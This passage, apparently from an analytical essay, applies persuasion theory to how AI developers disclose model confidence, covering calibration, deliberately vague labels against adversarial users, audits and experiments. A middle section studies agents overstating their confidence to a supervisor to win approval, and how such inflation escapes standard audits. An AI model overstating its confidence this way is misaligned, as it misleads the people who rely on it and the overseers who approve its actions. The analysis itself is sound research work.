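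One of their examples is a financial platform that earns more when users spend longer on it, and users spend longer when its forecasts are vague. The platform knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. For some payoffs, its best policy is to announce 15% when the chance is 5% and 85% when it is 95%, but to swap the two announcements on one day in nine.

Calibration protects the user from harm. Tang and colleagues show that receivers who act on predictions calibrated for their decisions could not, in hindsight, have gained much by consistently replacing one action with another. This protection weakens once the developer is allowed to be slightly miscalibrated. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) cap the average gap between the sender's stated probabilities and the true frequencies, and assume that the receiver takes each statement at face value. When the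 sender's payoff depends only on the prediction, the sender does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and reporting those in between accurately.

In the running example, a budget of 5 percentage points lets the developer report 75% confidence in 87% of answers, although only 69% of those are right. The user relies on all of them and loses 0.2 on average, so even a small calibration error can leave a trusting user worse off than with no model.

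A badly calibrated message can still be useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that were well posed and still open, it gave itself a 62% chance on average but settled nine, or 10%. It did better on the conjectures it was more confident about, settling 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who knew this record could use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, without treating them as accurate probabilities.

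### When vagueness protects people

If some users are adversarial, the developer has concerns beyond the user's gain. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real system.

As before, an answer is right with probability 0.6. Benign users gain 1 from relying on a right answer and lose 1 from relying on a wrong one, so they rely on an answer whenever they think the probability that it is right is at least 0.5. Adversarial users lose three times as much from acting on a wrong answer as they gain from acting on a right one, so they act only if they think this probability is above 0.75. When they act on a right answer, they cause harm of 3. The developer's payoff is the benign users' gains minus this harm.

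The developer compares three policies. Under full disclosure, every user learns whether the answer is right. Partial disclosure labels every right answer and half of the wrong ones "probably right", and the rest "wrong". Under silence, users get the answer with no comment on its reliability.

| | Gain per benign user | Harm per adversarial user | Value with 5% adversarial | Value with 10% | Value with 20% |
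|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Partial disclosure | 0.4 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Silence | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

"Probably right" brings everyone's belief to 0.75, which is more than benign users need to act on the answer and slightly less than adversarial users need. Compared with full disclosure, each benign user loses 0.2 and each adversarial user does 1.8 less harm, so "probably right" is better when more than 0.2/(1.8 + 0.2) = 10% of users are adversarial. The concave closure shows that no other policy does better, so full disclosure is optimal below 10% and partial disclosure is optimal above it. Silence is never the best policy here, though it beats full disclosure once more than about 18% of users are adversarial.

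The benefit of partial disclosure depends on how cautious adversarial users are. If they risked little by failing, as a spammer might, and acted at any belief above 0.5, they would act on every right answer under all three policies and do the same harm, 1.8, under each. Vagueness would then hurt benign users without reducing that harm.

It also fails if adversarial users can test the answer. Someone who asks for code to break into a computer can first run it on their own machine. In the illustration, testing an answer labelled "probably right" is worthwhile unless the burden of testing exceeds three-quarters of the value of success. Asking again may be an even easier test. If the model draws a fresh label each time, a wrong answer gets "probably right" twice only a quarter of the time, so a user who sees the label twice can be 86% sure the answer is right. To prevent this, the developer would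 have to keep the label fixed, as with warnings.

Vagueness therefore protects people only when adversarial users need more certainty than benign users do and cannot test the answer themselves. Benign users can be cautious too, like the user in the running example, who gains nothing from such a label. (Whether a knowingly vague message is honest is a separate question.)

Identifying anonymous writers may be a real case that meets both conditions, because a wrong accusation can backfire and the accuser often cannot check whether a guess is right. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts, without web access or a list of candidates. It named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Across their tests, it was right 87% of the time when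 it stated a confidence of 25% or more. A vindictive author who knew this could tell when a guess was good enough to act on. Having the model state lower numbers would not help, because anyone who knew its record would read "25%" as a strong guess. To withhold the information, the developer would have to make the model describe strong and weak guesses in the same way.

### When the developer's information is noisy

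These examples assume that the developer knows whether an answer is right. *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (Hossain, Mladenovic and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption in a model of a social media platform. The platform wants people to share fewer false posts, but in the harder version of the model its users care only about popularity. When a user drafts a post, the platform's classifiers predict whether it is true and whether it will be popular. The platform then advises the user whether to share it, following a policy it announced beforehand.

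In their example, 30% of drafts are false, half would be popular, and each classifier is right 90% of the time. Without advice, the user shares everything. The platform's best policy is to advise against sharing any draft that looks false and unpopular, and about 23% of those that look false and popular. Three-quarters of the drafts it advises against would have been unpopular, which is just enough for the user to follow the advice. False posts fall from 30% to 17% of what the user shares, and the user is no worse off. With perfect classifiers, the platform could advise against sharing a third of the false and popular drafts, and false posts would fall to 12.5% of what the user shares.

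Noisy information weakens a platform's influence because the platform can't make users more certain than its own information allows. The same limit applies to a chat model that checks its own answers. Suppose the check in the running example gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Even an answer that passes is right only 93% of the time, so no message could persuade a user who needed to be 95% sure before relying on it. For the user in the running example, the highest rate of reliance the developer can obtain falls from 80% to 75%.

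When there are more than two categories, a more accurate classifier is not necessarily better for this purpose, because it may separate some categories better but others worse. Hossain and colleagues prove that, for classifiers with symmetric errors, a new classifier is sure to be at least as good for the platform as the old one in every case only if the platform could use it to reproduce every policy the old one allowed.

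Tests of the method used synthetic data with three levels of truth and three of popularity. The share of misinformation among shared posts fell by about 20% when both classifiers had error rates below 15%, and by about 10% even when the classifiers were poor. Errors about truth reduced the benefit more than errors about popularity did. The simulated users were perfectly rational, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

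When a user wants to spread falsehoods, the platform's best policy is to send messages that reveal nothing. Hossain and colleagues say that platforms would still need to identify and ban such users. Their platform designs its messages for one user whose aims it knows, but a chat developer that sends everyone the same message has to make the compromise described above.

### Why a model may overstate its confidence

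A model may also have an incentive to misreport its confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that reports its confidence before it acts. A supervisor approves the action only if the reported confidence is high enough, and the agent's reward depends on its calibration and the work it gets approved. They prove that if the most helpful action on some tasks is less likely to succeed than the supervisor requires, the agent can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at once. It can leave those tasks to someone else, overstate its confidence, or choose a safer and less helpful action.

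The proof compares two rewards. The agent's calibration score is the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. If the true chance of success is $p$, stating $r$ instead of $p$ lowers the expected score by $(r-p)^2$. When approval requires a stated confidence of at least $t$, the agent does better to overstate if

$$w_A R>w_C\,(t-p)^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, and $w_A$ and $w_C$ are the weights on approved work and calibration.

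A chat user who relies on an answer only when its stated confidence is at least 75% is analogous to such a supervisor. Suppose training gives calibration a weight of 1 and adds a reward of 0.04 whenever the user relies on an answer. The model then scores highest by stating 75% for every answer whose true chance of being right is between 55% and 75%. The user cannot tell these answers apart, even though training rewarded calibration.

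A user who understood this could demand a stated confidence of 95%. The model would then overstate its confidence only for answers with a true chance of being correct of at least 75%, which are exactly the ones the user wants to rely on. Lovén and colleagues prove that a higher threshold works this way if the reward for approval isn't too large. In the example, the limit is 0.0625. With a larger reward, the model would state 100% even for some answers that the user should ignore.

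Overstated confidence is slow to detect. Their bound implies that about 600 comparable answers are enough to detect an exaggeration of 10 percentage points with at most a 5% chance of either kind of error. A standard audit, which groups answers by stated confidence and counts how many are right, can also miss overstatement on individual tasks. An agent that always reported its average success rate would pass, and if that average were above the threshold, the supervisor would approve everything. The theorem therefore requires the stated confidence to be accurate for each task.

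They tested the mechanism on three small open-weight models. In the main experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B attempted 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding. For each question, a program chose one of up to 32 attempts, scoring each on calibration plus a bonus for clearing the confidence threshold. The models' confidence came from the probabilities they assigned to their own words. With 32 attempts and no bonus, selection halved the Brier score, where lower is better. Giving the bonus four times the weight of calibration made the Brier score 41% worse than with no bonus. With a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the chosen attempts on difficult questions had a confidence just above it, compared with 19% without selection. The program was built to favour attempts that cleared the threshold, so the experiment illustrates the incentive but does not show that ordinary training produces the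 same behaviour.

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. The developer can bind the agent to report truthfully and pass difficult tasks to a competent person or system, or it can have a separate critic report the agent's confidence and reward the critic only for accuracy. The critic removes the incentive to overstate, but it needs as much information about the agent's chances of success as the agent has.

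### How well calibrated models are

Recent measurements mostly find that models are overconfident, though the degree varies greatly by model and task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. In one set, the models had to guess how long a person would live and estimate how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the truth. Official life tables supplied the correct probability. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined newer models that gather evidence before answering.

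| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets of questions (Michael and colleagues) | 11 models | 88% | 79% |
| Guessing a lifespan to within a year (Michael and colleagues) | 11 models | 34% | 10% |
| Answering from gathered evidence (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*) | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 98% | about 82% |
| Settling open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

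Michael and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on difficult questions and often underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. Users are therefore most likely to see inflated confidence when the answer is least reliable. On the lifespan questions, the average calibration error was about 4 percentage points for reasoning models and 15 for other models.

Some current models do much better. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence on the straightforward questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, its confidence averaged about 95% and it was right 95% of the time. It became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried among other material. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found Claude Sonnet 5 the best calibrated of eight models, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points on a difficult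 benchmark, and the largest gap for any model was 60 points. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models that judged whether text contained made-up claims were overconfident by 16 and 18 points.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

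Some questions in that benchmark asked for a particular word from a well-known book. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models accounted for most of the refusals on these questions, usually citing copyright, while Anthropic's models and the Gemini 3 models almost always answered and stated low confidence when unsure. Users learn more from a low-confidence answer than from such a refusal.

A model's stated confidence can also reveal almost nothing about whether a particular answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to infer writers' ages from their answers. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right (a correlation of 0.12). For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong. On this task, stated confidence varied more between models than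 between right and wrong answers.

A model's internal activity may still contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but a nearly unrelated pattern of internal activity governed the confidence they stated. Adjusting that pattern to match the accuracy signal substantially reduced the calibration error. A developer with access to such a signal could disclose more about uncertainty than the model's words do.

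## What commitment the theory requires

Even a developer with a good internal signal of its model's accuracy would have to convince users that the model's words follow that signal. The optimal policies described so far are based on the assumption that users already believe this.

To commit to a policy, a developer must fix it in advance, tell users what it is and follow it. A developer can do some of these and fail at others. If it follows a good policy but doesn't tell users, they have to guess what "confident" means. If it announces a policy but doesn't follow it, users who suspect this will disregard the announcement.

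### What happens without commitment

In the running example, reliance falls from 80% to zero when nothing holds the developer to its policy. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, give a short argument that covers any set of messages, so a finer scale of confidence or more careful wording would not help. If any message led the user to rely on an answer, the developer would send only the messages that produced the most reliance, whether or not the answer was right. The user would then have to be willing to rely after every message the developer sends. That is impossible, because the user's beliefs after those messages average to the prior of 0.6, and relying requires 0.75.

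A developer doesn't need commitment if it gives the user's utility a weight $w$ above 1/3. Reliance on a wrong answer is worth $1-3w$ to the developer, which is negative at such weights, so the developer wants to hedge on wrong answers even if it has promised nothing. (This is also the weight at which full disclosure became the optimal policy.) Commitment is also unnecessary when the model is right at least 75% of the time, because the user then relies on every answer anyway.

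Warnings to attackers are harder to sustain. A captain with no commitment would announce a marshal on every flight without one, to scare the attacker off, and stay silent on flights with one, so that the marshal could make an arrest. An attacker who understood this would ignore the announcements, and the defender's payoff would fall from −0.2 back to −0.65. The hospital would also be tempted to skip its audits, because once a warning has made the snooper quit, only legitimate employees continue, and auditing them catches nobody.

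### Policies that bind some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender whose announced policy is only partly binding. With some probability the policy determines the message. Otherwise the sender sees the state and can send any message, and the receiver can't tell which has happened.

In the running example, a developer that is free to choose always says "confident", so its official policy has to compensate by being stricter than under full commitment.

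| Share of replies that follow the official policy | Official chance of "confident" when wrong | Actual chance | Belief after "confident" | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0% |

The developer keeps its full payoff until half of its replies fall outside the policy, and then loses all of it. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever commitment is valuable to a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, a slight loss of credibility causes a similar sudden drop at some prior and some level of credibility. The drop rarely occurs at full credibility, so occasional lapses by an otherwise reliable sender usually do little damage.

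A receiver can even do better when the sender is less credible. In the paper's main example, a head of state asks the central bank for a report that will persuade a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can make a large investment, a small one or none. If the bank is fully independent, the best report for the leader is a vague one, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the leader can tamper with the report a third of the time, a vague report no longer persuades the firm to make a large investment, so the leader commissions one that fully reveals the state of the economy. The firm's expected profit then rises to 1/3. This can't happen in the running example, where the user has only two choices, but it might if the user could also check an answer.

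### When outsiders can only count messages

A university's grade distribution may be public even though outsiders can't see how it grades each student. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender can't gain by secretly changing which states get which messages while keeping the overall frequency of each message the same.

A school and a used-car dealer would choose the same policy under full commitment. Both examples use the numbers from the prosecutor and judge example, so the best policy passes all the good items and three in seven of the bad ones. The school gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one, so it has no reason to swap their grades, and its policy is credible. The dealer earns the same from any sale but would rather keep a good unsold car than a bad one. He can fail all the good cars and pass the same number of additional bad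 ones without changing the total numbers of passes and fails. Buyers foresee this, so no car sells under any credible policy.

When the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, every policy is credible. A developer that cares only about reliance is one such sender. If it labels about 80% of answers "confident", moving the label from a right answer to a wrong one leaves reliance unchanged. If the developer also cares somewhat about users' welfare, moving the label this way makes it worse off. But if it earned more from wrong answers, perhaps because users paid for extra messages to sort them out, it would be in the dealer's position.

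The air marshals' defender is in that position too. Its policy is to stay silent on two of the 20 flights, both without marshals. It could instead stay silent on two flights that have marshals and announce a marshal on each of the other 18. The number of announcements would be the same, but an attacker who trusted the policy would now attack only guarded flights, raising the defender's payoff from −0.2 to 0.1. Lin and Liu prove that no useful information is credible when interests conflict in this way. By analogy, if a developer published only the number of its warnings, attackers would have no reason to believe them, whereas counts of "confident" labels could support trust in the labels.

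Over repeated use, the receiver can use such counts to enforce the commitment. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) models a receiver who keeps a quota for each message. In the running example, the user could divide answers into blocks of 1,000, act on the first 800 "confident" messages in each block and treat any further ones as hedges. The developer would then gain nothing by using the word more often. Jain proves that a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state can get arbitrarily close to its full-commitment payoff this way, even if it never learns what the receiver did. The result requires both sides to tolerate small departures from their best choice. In an earlier model by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos that allows no such departures, repetition does not help this kind of sender.

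### Penalties for false claims

In *Costly miscalibration*, the sender's messages are probabilities, and the sender incurs a penalty for any gap between what it claims and what is true. The receiver never sees the sender's policy. The penalty's intensity, $\lambda$, reflects how much reputation the sender loses per unit of error and how easily others can collect the data to detect the error.

Suppose the developer truthfully says "75% likely to be right" about 80% of answers. Making the same claim about a further small share $\varepsilon$ of answers, all wrong, adds $0.75\,\varepsilon$ to the average gap. (The gap is measured by total-variation distance, which with two states is the difference between the claimed and true probabilities.) If the user follows the claim with probability $x$, the developer gains $x\varepsilon$ and loses $0.75\,\lambda\varepsilon$, so it stays honest only if $x\le0.75\,\lambda$.

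| Penalty intensity ($\lambda$) | How often the user follows "75% likely" | Overall reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 1.33 or more | always | 80% |

With two states, a sender that faces weak penalties has to accept that users will often ignore it. With more states, it can also make more extreme claims, which carry heavier penalties when wrong because the errors are larger. Guo and Shmaya give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who must cancel less than 1% of bookings. Two customers with recent cancellations can already suspect that the label is wrong.

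A heavy penalty for inaccurate probabilities gives the developer its full-commitment payoff, which leaves the user with no gain. In other models, the sender must name the state itself and is penalized for each lie. Heavy penalties then lead to full disclosure, which would be worth 0.6 to the user. So anyone who designs a penalty has to decide whether to punish only inaccurate probabilities or vagueness as well.

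A sender can also commit to payments instead of a disclosure policy. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that a sender who commits to a private lottery over payment schemes can achieve the same payoff as one who commits to the best disclosure policy.

### Reputation

A developer that answers millions of questions might keep its word just to protect its future credibility. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, find that this motive fully replaces commitment for a patient sender only if receivers can monitor the sender perfectly and the best policy involves no randomness. The running example fails the second condition because its policy has the model say "confident" about a random half of wrong answers. When the model says "confident" about a wrong answer, nobody can tell whether the policy allowed it or the developer broke the policy. A developer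 could remove this doubt by drawing its random numbers in advance and giving them to an auditor.

A less detailed record can work better than a fully public one. According to the later journal version of *Persuasion for the long run*, a fully public record often forces receivers to punish an honest sender occasionally, even if they monitor its accuracy perfectly. If the record contains only coarse summary statistics, as online ratings often do, a sender can get its full-commitment payoff without these punishments.

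Ratings also miss the errors that nobody notices. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a score that rises when a seller admits a defect and falls only when a buyer catches a lie. If the seller lies about a share $u$ of defective goods and buyers catch a share $\gamma$ of the lies, the update rule makes the score settle near

$$\frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}.$$

Suppose users catch one in five of the wrong answers that a model labels "confident". The developer can then have the model label five in six wrong answers "confident" and still get an honesty score of 50%, which is the true rate under its full-commitment policy. Users who trust the score rely on 93% of answers and lose 0.4 on average.

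Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when the score adjusts slowly, the whole benefit of managing it comes from undetected lies. If receivers know the detection rate and correct for it, the sender does best by always being honest or always lying. The sender gains nothing by building up trust and then exploiting it, unless demand is seasonal.

### Evidence that the sender can't fake

A sender with no commitment can still persuade if it can show proof. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender that privately runs as many tests as it can and reveals whichever results it likes. The sender can hide results but can't invent them, and the receiver doesn't know how many tests it ran.

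Their example uses the same payoffs as the running example, with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The number of tests the sender can run follows a geometric distribution with a mean of two. The sender uses a test that passes every good product and one in five bad ones, repeats it as often as possible, and reports a pass if there is one. A single test, reported honestly, would raise the buyer's belief that the product is good to 5/6 after a pass. With repeated attempts, a third of bad products get a pass, so a buyer who understands this raises that belief to exactly 3/4. The sender persuades the buyer two-thirds of the time, the same as with full commitment.

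Arieli and Stewart prove that this works in general if the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response that is no better for the sender than any outcome of the full-commitment policy. Such a response always exists when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state.

Uncertainty about hidden tests can still hurt a sender. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, assume that the sender commits to one public test but may secretly run more. In their example, the receiver takes action 0 if the probability of a good state is below 1/3, action 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 3 if it is higher. When the receiver's belief is 1/2, the sender is tempted to learn the state from a secret test and report it only if it is good. The receiver expects this and becomes suspicious of silence, so the sender can end up with less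 than its full-commitment payoff. The running example avoids this problem because the user's belief ends up at either 0 or 0.75. The user already relies on the answer at 0.75, and no evidence can raise a belief of 0.

A model's statement that it is confident is not evidence of this kind, because the model could say it about anything. A proof the user can check, or a program the user can run, comes much closer. If a developer generates several answers and shows the user one that passes a check, it is repeating a test in the way Arieli and Stewart describe, so the user should give the pass less weight than if the model had tried once.

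### What could bind an AI developer

Training helps a developer fix a policy in advance and make the model follow it. The trained model applies what it has learned to each request, and no employee decides case by case whether a bluff would be worthwhile. But training may not produce the intended behaviour, and models vary in how consistently they refuse. The developer can also change the policy later by retraining the model or changing the instructions and filters around it.

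Users can learn the policy from published rules, but the theory requires more detail than a description in words usually gives. In the running example, the user has to know how often the model labels wrong answers "confident".

An outside audit could measure this. In Zhang and Li's model, a policy binds only some of the time, and the user sees neither the policy nor whether it applied. A trusted certifier first publishes a sample of messages with the true state in each case. The user needs to work out only how often each message was right, not which messages were binding. Zhang and Li prove that if following the recommendations is the user's best choice given that record, doing so is an equilibrium, in which the sender has no reason to deviate either.

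An audit can't confirm a policy that leaves the user exactly indifferent, because sampling error makes it impossible to rule out that slightly fewer than 75% of "confident" answers are right. If the developer instead says "confident" about 37.5% of wrong answers, 80% of its "confident" answers are right. About 750 graded "confident" answers are then enough to distinguish 80% from 75% with a 5% chance of each kind of error. This more honest policy lowers the share of answers the user relies on only from 80% to 75%.

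Outsiders can also test a model by asking it thousands of questions. Guo and Shmaya ran a similar test on the property website Redfin, which defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. The site's algorithm was secret, but they tracked 2,150 hot homes around Chicago in 2018 and found that only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. A tester can check a model's confidence in the same way, using questions with known answers. Warnings are harder to test because an outsider can count them but can't see whether anyone reviewed the request.

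All such checks depend on the tested system being the one people use. Zhang and Li assume this, and also that the developer can't influence the sample. But a developer can change a policy within days, and after an unannounced update, the old audit no longer describes the system people use.

Differences between users cause a similar problem. Suppose auditors see the optimal policy, but one user in five gets a version that says "confident" about everything, and users can't tell which version they have. On average the model then says "confident" about 60% of wrong answers, users' belief that a "confident" answer is right falls to 0.71, and well-informed users stop relying on it. They would still have just enough reason to rely on it if the other four in five got the more honest policy, which says "confident" about 37.5% of wrong answers.

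Many users will never read a policy, but they may benefit from others who do. Suppose some users always trust the word "confident", while the rest know the policy and respond rationally. If the developer says "confident" about half of its wrong answers, everyone relies on 80% of answers. If it says "confident" about everything, the trusting users rely on every answer and the informed users on none. The developer therefore prefers the more honest policy as long as more than 20% of users are informed. Below that share, it does better by saying "confident" about everything, which exploits the trusting users, who lose 0.6 on average.

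People may also read a policy and doubt it. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) models receivers who start by accepting the announced policy but suspect that its messages may be uninformative.

### Attackers read the policy too

A warning deters attackers only if they believe such warnings are true often enough. The developer therefore has to let attackers know something about its policy, and they can use what they learn.

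Randomizing reviews limits how much an attacker gains from knowing the schedule. In the example with one reviewer and two topics, the best random schedule makes both topics equally attractive to the attacker, so publishing the odds doesn't help him choose. Publishing a poor schedule would help him. If the reviewer divides her time equally, an attacker who picks a topic at random expects a payoff of 0.5, while one who knows the schedule expects 1. A developer should therefore be reluctant to publish review rates that it hasn't designed to withstand publication.

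A filter's rules for recognising harmful requests usually involve no randomness, so an attacker who knows which wording triggers the filter can avoid it every time. This suggests that a developer could publish how often it reviews warned requests, and let an auditor confirm the figure, while keeping secret its detection rules and which requests it chooses to review. The developer may not be able to keep the rules entirely secret, since attackers can learn them by sampling the model, as an honest tester would.

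### Penalising a model for withholding

One objection is that developers don't need this theory, because they choose what a model's training rewards. They could train the model to reveal all the information it has by heavily penalising it for withholding any.

This treats the model as the only sender. Developers can shape the model's incentives through training, whereas persuasion theory takes a prosecutor's incentives as given. The difficulty is making the model truthful. A penalty works only where the developer can detect a false or missing statement, and rewarding the model when users rely on it can teach it to overstate its confidence, as in the example based on Lovén and colleagues' work.

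The developer is also a sender, and it decides what to penalise. It might not want its model to reveal everything to a poisoner, and if enough users are adversarial, a vague label can serve it better than full disclosure, as in the earlier illustration. A developer that wanted only to make users rely on its model could train it to label half of its wrong answers "confident". In each case the reward implements the developer's disclosure policy, and users still have to ask whether that policy serves them.

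Deb, Pai and Said (2026), in *Indirect Persuasion*, analyse a similar chain, in which a principal who doesn't know the state wants to influence a receiver and must get the information from an agent whose messages are public. They prove that the principal can achieve the best result by committing only to the agent's employment contract. They apply this to a brokerage that employs an analyst, and the resulting scheme closely resembles the investment ratings that brokerages publish. By analogy, a developer that committed to a known training reward might not need to make a separate promise about each message. The analogy is loose, because training doesn't reliably make a model pursue its reward.

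Binding the developer also doesn't determine who benefits. Lin and colleagues compare ordinary persuasion to an ultimatum, in which the sender proposes a policy and the receiver can only follow it or ignore it. In the running example, the developer moves first and the user gains nothing. Suppose a large customer, such as a hospital buying the model for its staff, could commit first to ignoring the model unless it hedged on every wrong answer. The developer would accept, because it would rather have the staff rely on 60% of answers than on none, and the staff would gain 0.6 per answer.

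## Experiments with people and with language models

The theory assumes that receivers know the sender's policy, update by Bayes' rule and choose the best action even when it is only slightly better than the alternatives. It also assumes that senders exploit every freedom they have. Experiments with people and with language models have mostly tested these assumptions one at a time.

### How people use partial information

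*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond to a partly informative message as a Bayesian would. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer on their own or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about £0.10.

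Some participants saw an accuracy label on every system. All the good systems and one in three of the bad ones had a high label. A low label therefore proved that a system was bad, while a high label, like "confident" in the running example, made it more likely that a system was good without guaranteeing it.

Suppose six of the ten systems are bad. Then four good systems and two bad ones have a high label, and a system with that label is right (4 × 90% + 2 × 15%)/6 = 65% of the time. Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. A Bayesian participant with that accuracy should delegate every decision when there are labels and none when there aren't, because a system picked at random is right only 45% of the time.

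| Bad systems in the pool | Accuracy of a random system | Accuracy of a high-label system | Delegations to bad systems, no labels | Delegations to bad systems, with labels | Expected from picking high labels at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

The labels helped people choose between systems. Participants who saw them got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the improvement was not statistically significant.

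Erlei and colleagues say participants with labels chose bad systems too often, by 15 percentage points with six bad systems and by 55 with nine. They appear to have used the wrong benchmark, the share of all ten systems that are bad but have a high label (20% and 30%). A participant who avoids low labels chooses only among systems with high labels, and the last column of the table shows what share of those are bad. Compared with that share, participants chose bad systems almost exactly as often as expected when there were six and about 10 points too often when there were nine.

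Participants were much worse at deciding whether to delegate at all, and labels made no significant difference to how often they delegated. Overall, participants with and without labels delegated 60% of decisions with three bad systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine. With nine bad systems, even a high-label system was less accurate than the participants' assumed accuracy, so a Bayesian would never have delegated.

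Another 30 participants had full information about a pool with one good system. They could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and so lost about five correct answers in 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may explain this.

In the running example, the developer gains by calling wrong answers "confident" only because reliance jumps from 0% to 100% at a belief of 0.75. If reliance rose in proportion to belief, average reliance would be the same under every disclosure policy. The experiment suggests that people's reliance changes less abruptly than the theory assumes, though it does not measure reliance across the full range of beliefs.

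### Whether people understand commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested commitment in the laboratory, with people as senders and receivers. They compared two sets of rules under which commitment should have opposite effects. If senders can say anything, receivers ignore an uncommitted sender, so commitment should increase the information that gets through. If senders can withhold facts but can't misstate them, receivers treat silence as bad news, and an uncommitted sender ends up revealing everything. Commitment should then reduce the information that gets through, because it lets the sender promise to be vague.

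Behaviour shifted in both of the predicted directions, so people respond to commitment. But some senders did not fully exploit it, which the paper calls "commitment blindness". They conveyed too little when they could say anything and too much when they could only withhold information. As a result, receivers learned more when senders could only withhold, even where the theory predicts no difference. By analogy, a developer that wants users to be well informed may do better to give them evidence they can check than to announce a policy and rely on them to work out its implications.

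### People who ignore warnings

*Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with the kind of warning policy described in the section on security games. People playing attackers in an online game chose a computer to attack, sometimes saw a warning that it was being monitored, and then attacked or withdrew. Some warnings were bluffs. Players attacked far more often than perfectly rational attackers would have.

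Under the theory's best policy, a warned attacker is indifferent between attacking and giving up, and gives up only because of the tie-breaking rule. A real attacker who is slightly optimistic or enjoys the risk would therefore go ahead.

The air-marshal example shows how much this would hurt the defender. If a share $x$ of the attackers who hear an announcement attack anyway, the defender's payoff is

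$$-0.2-0.45x.$$

The payoff is −0.425 if half of them attack and −0.65, the same as with no announcements, if all of them do. So in this example, ignoring warnings can at worst cancel their benefit.

The defender could also bluff less, announcing a marshal on seven of the eleven unguarded flights instead of nine. An announcement would then be true 56% of the time, and an attacker who ignored it would expect to lose 0.125. But the attacker would hear no announcement, and so attack, on 20% of flights instead of 10%. Even if the more truthful announcements deterred every attacker who heard one, the defender would gain from the change only if more than 44% of attackers had been ignoring the original announcements.

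Cranford and colleagues explain their players' choices with a cognitive model in which each player estimates the outcome of an attack from similar situations earlier in the game. A player who ignores a bluff and succeeds is more likely to ignore the next warning. The researchers propose adapting the warnings to each attacker's experience. To do the same, an AI developer would have to recognise returning users.

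### How people rate refusals

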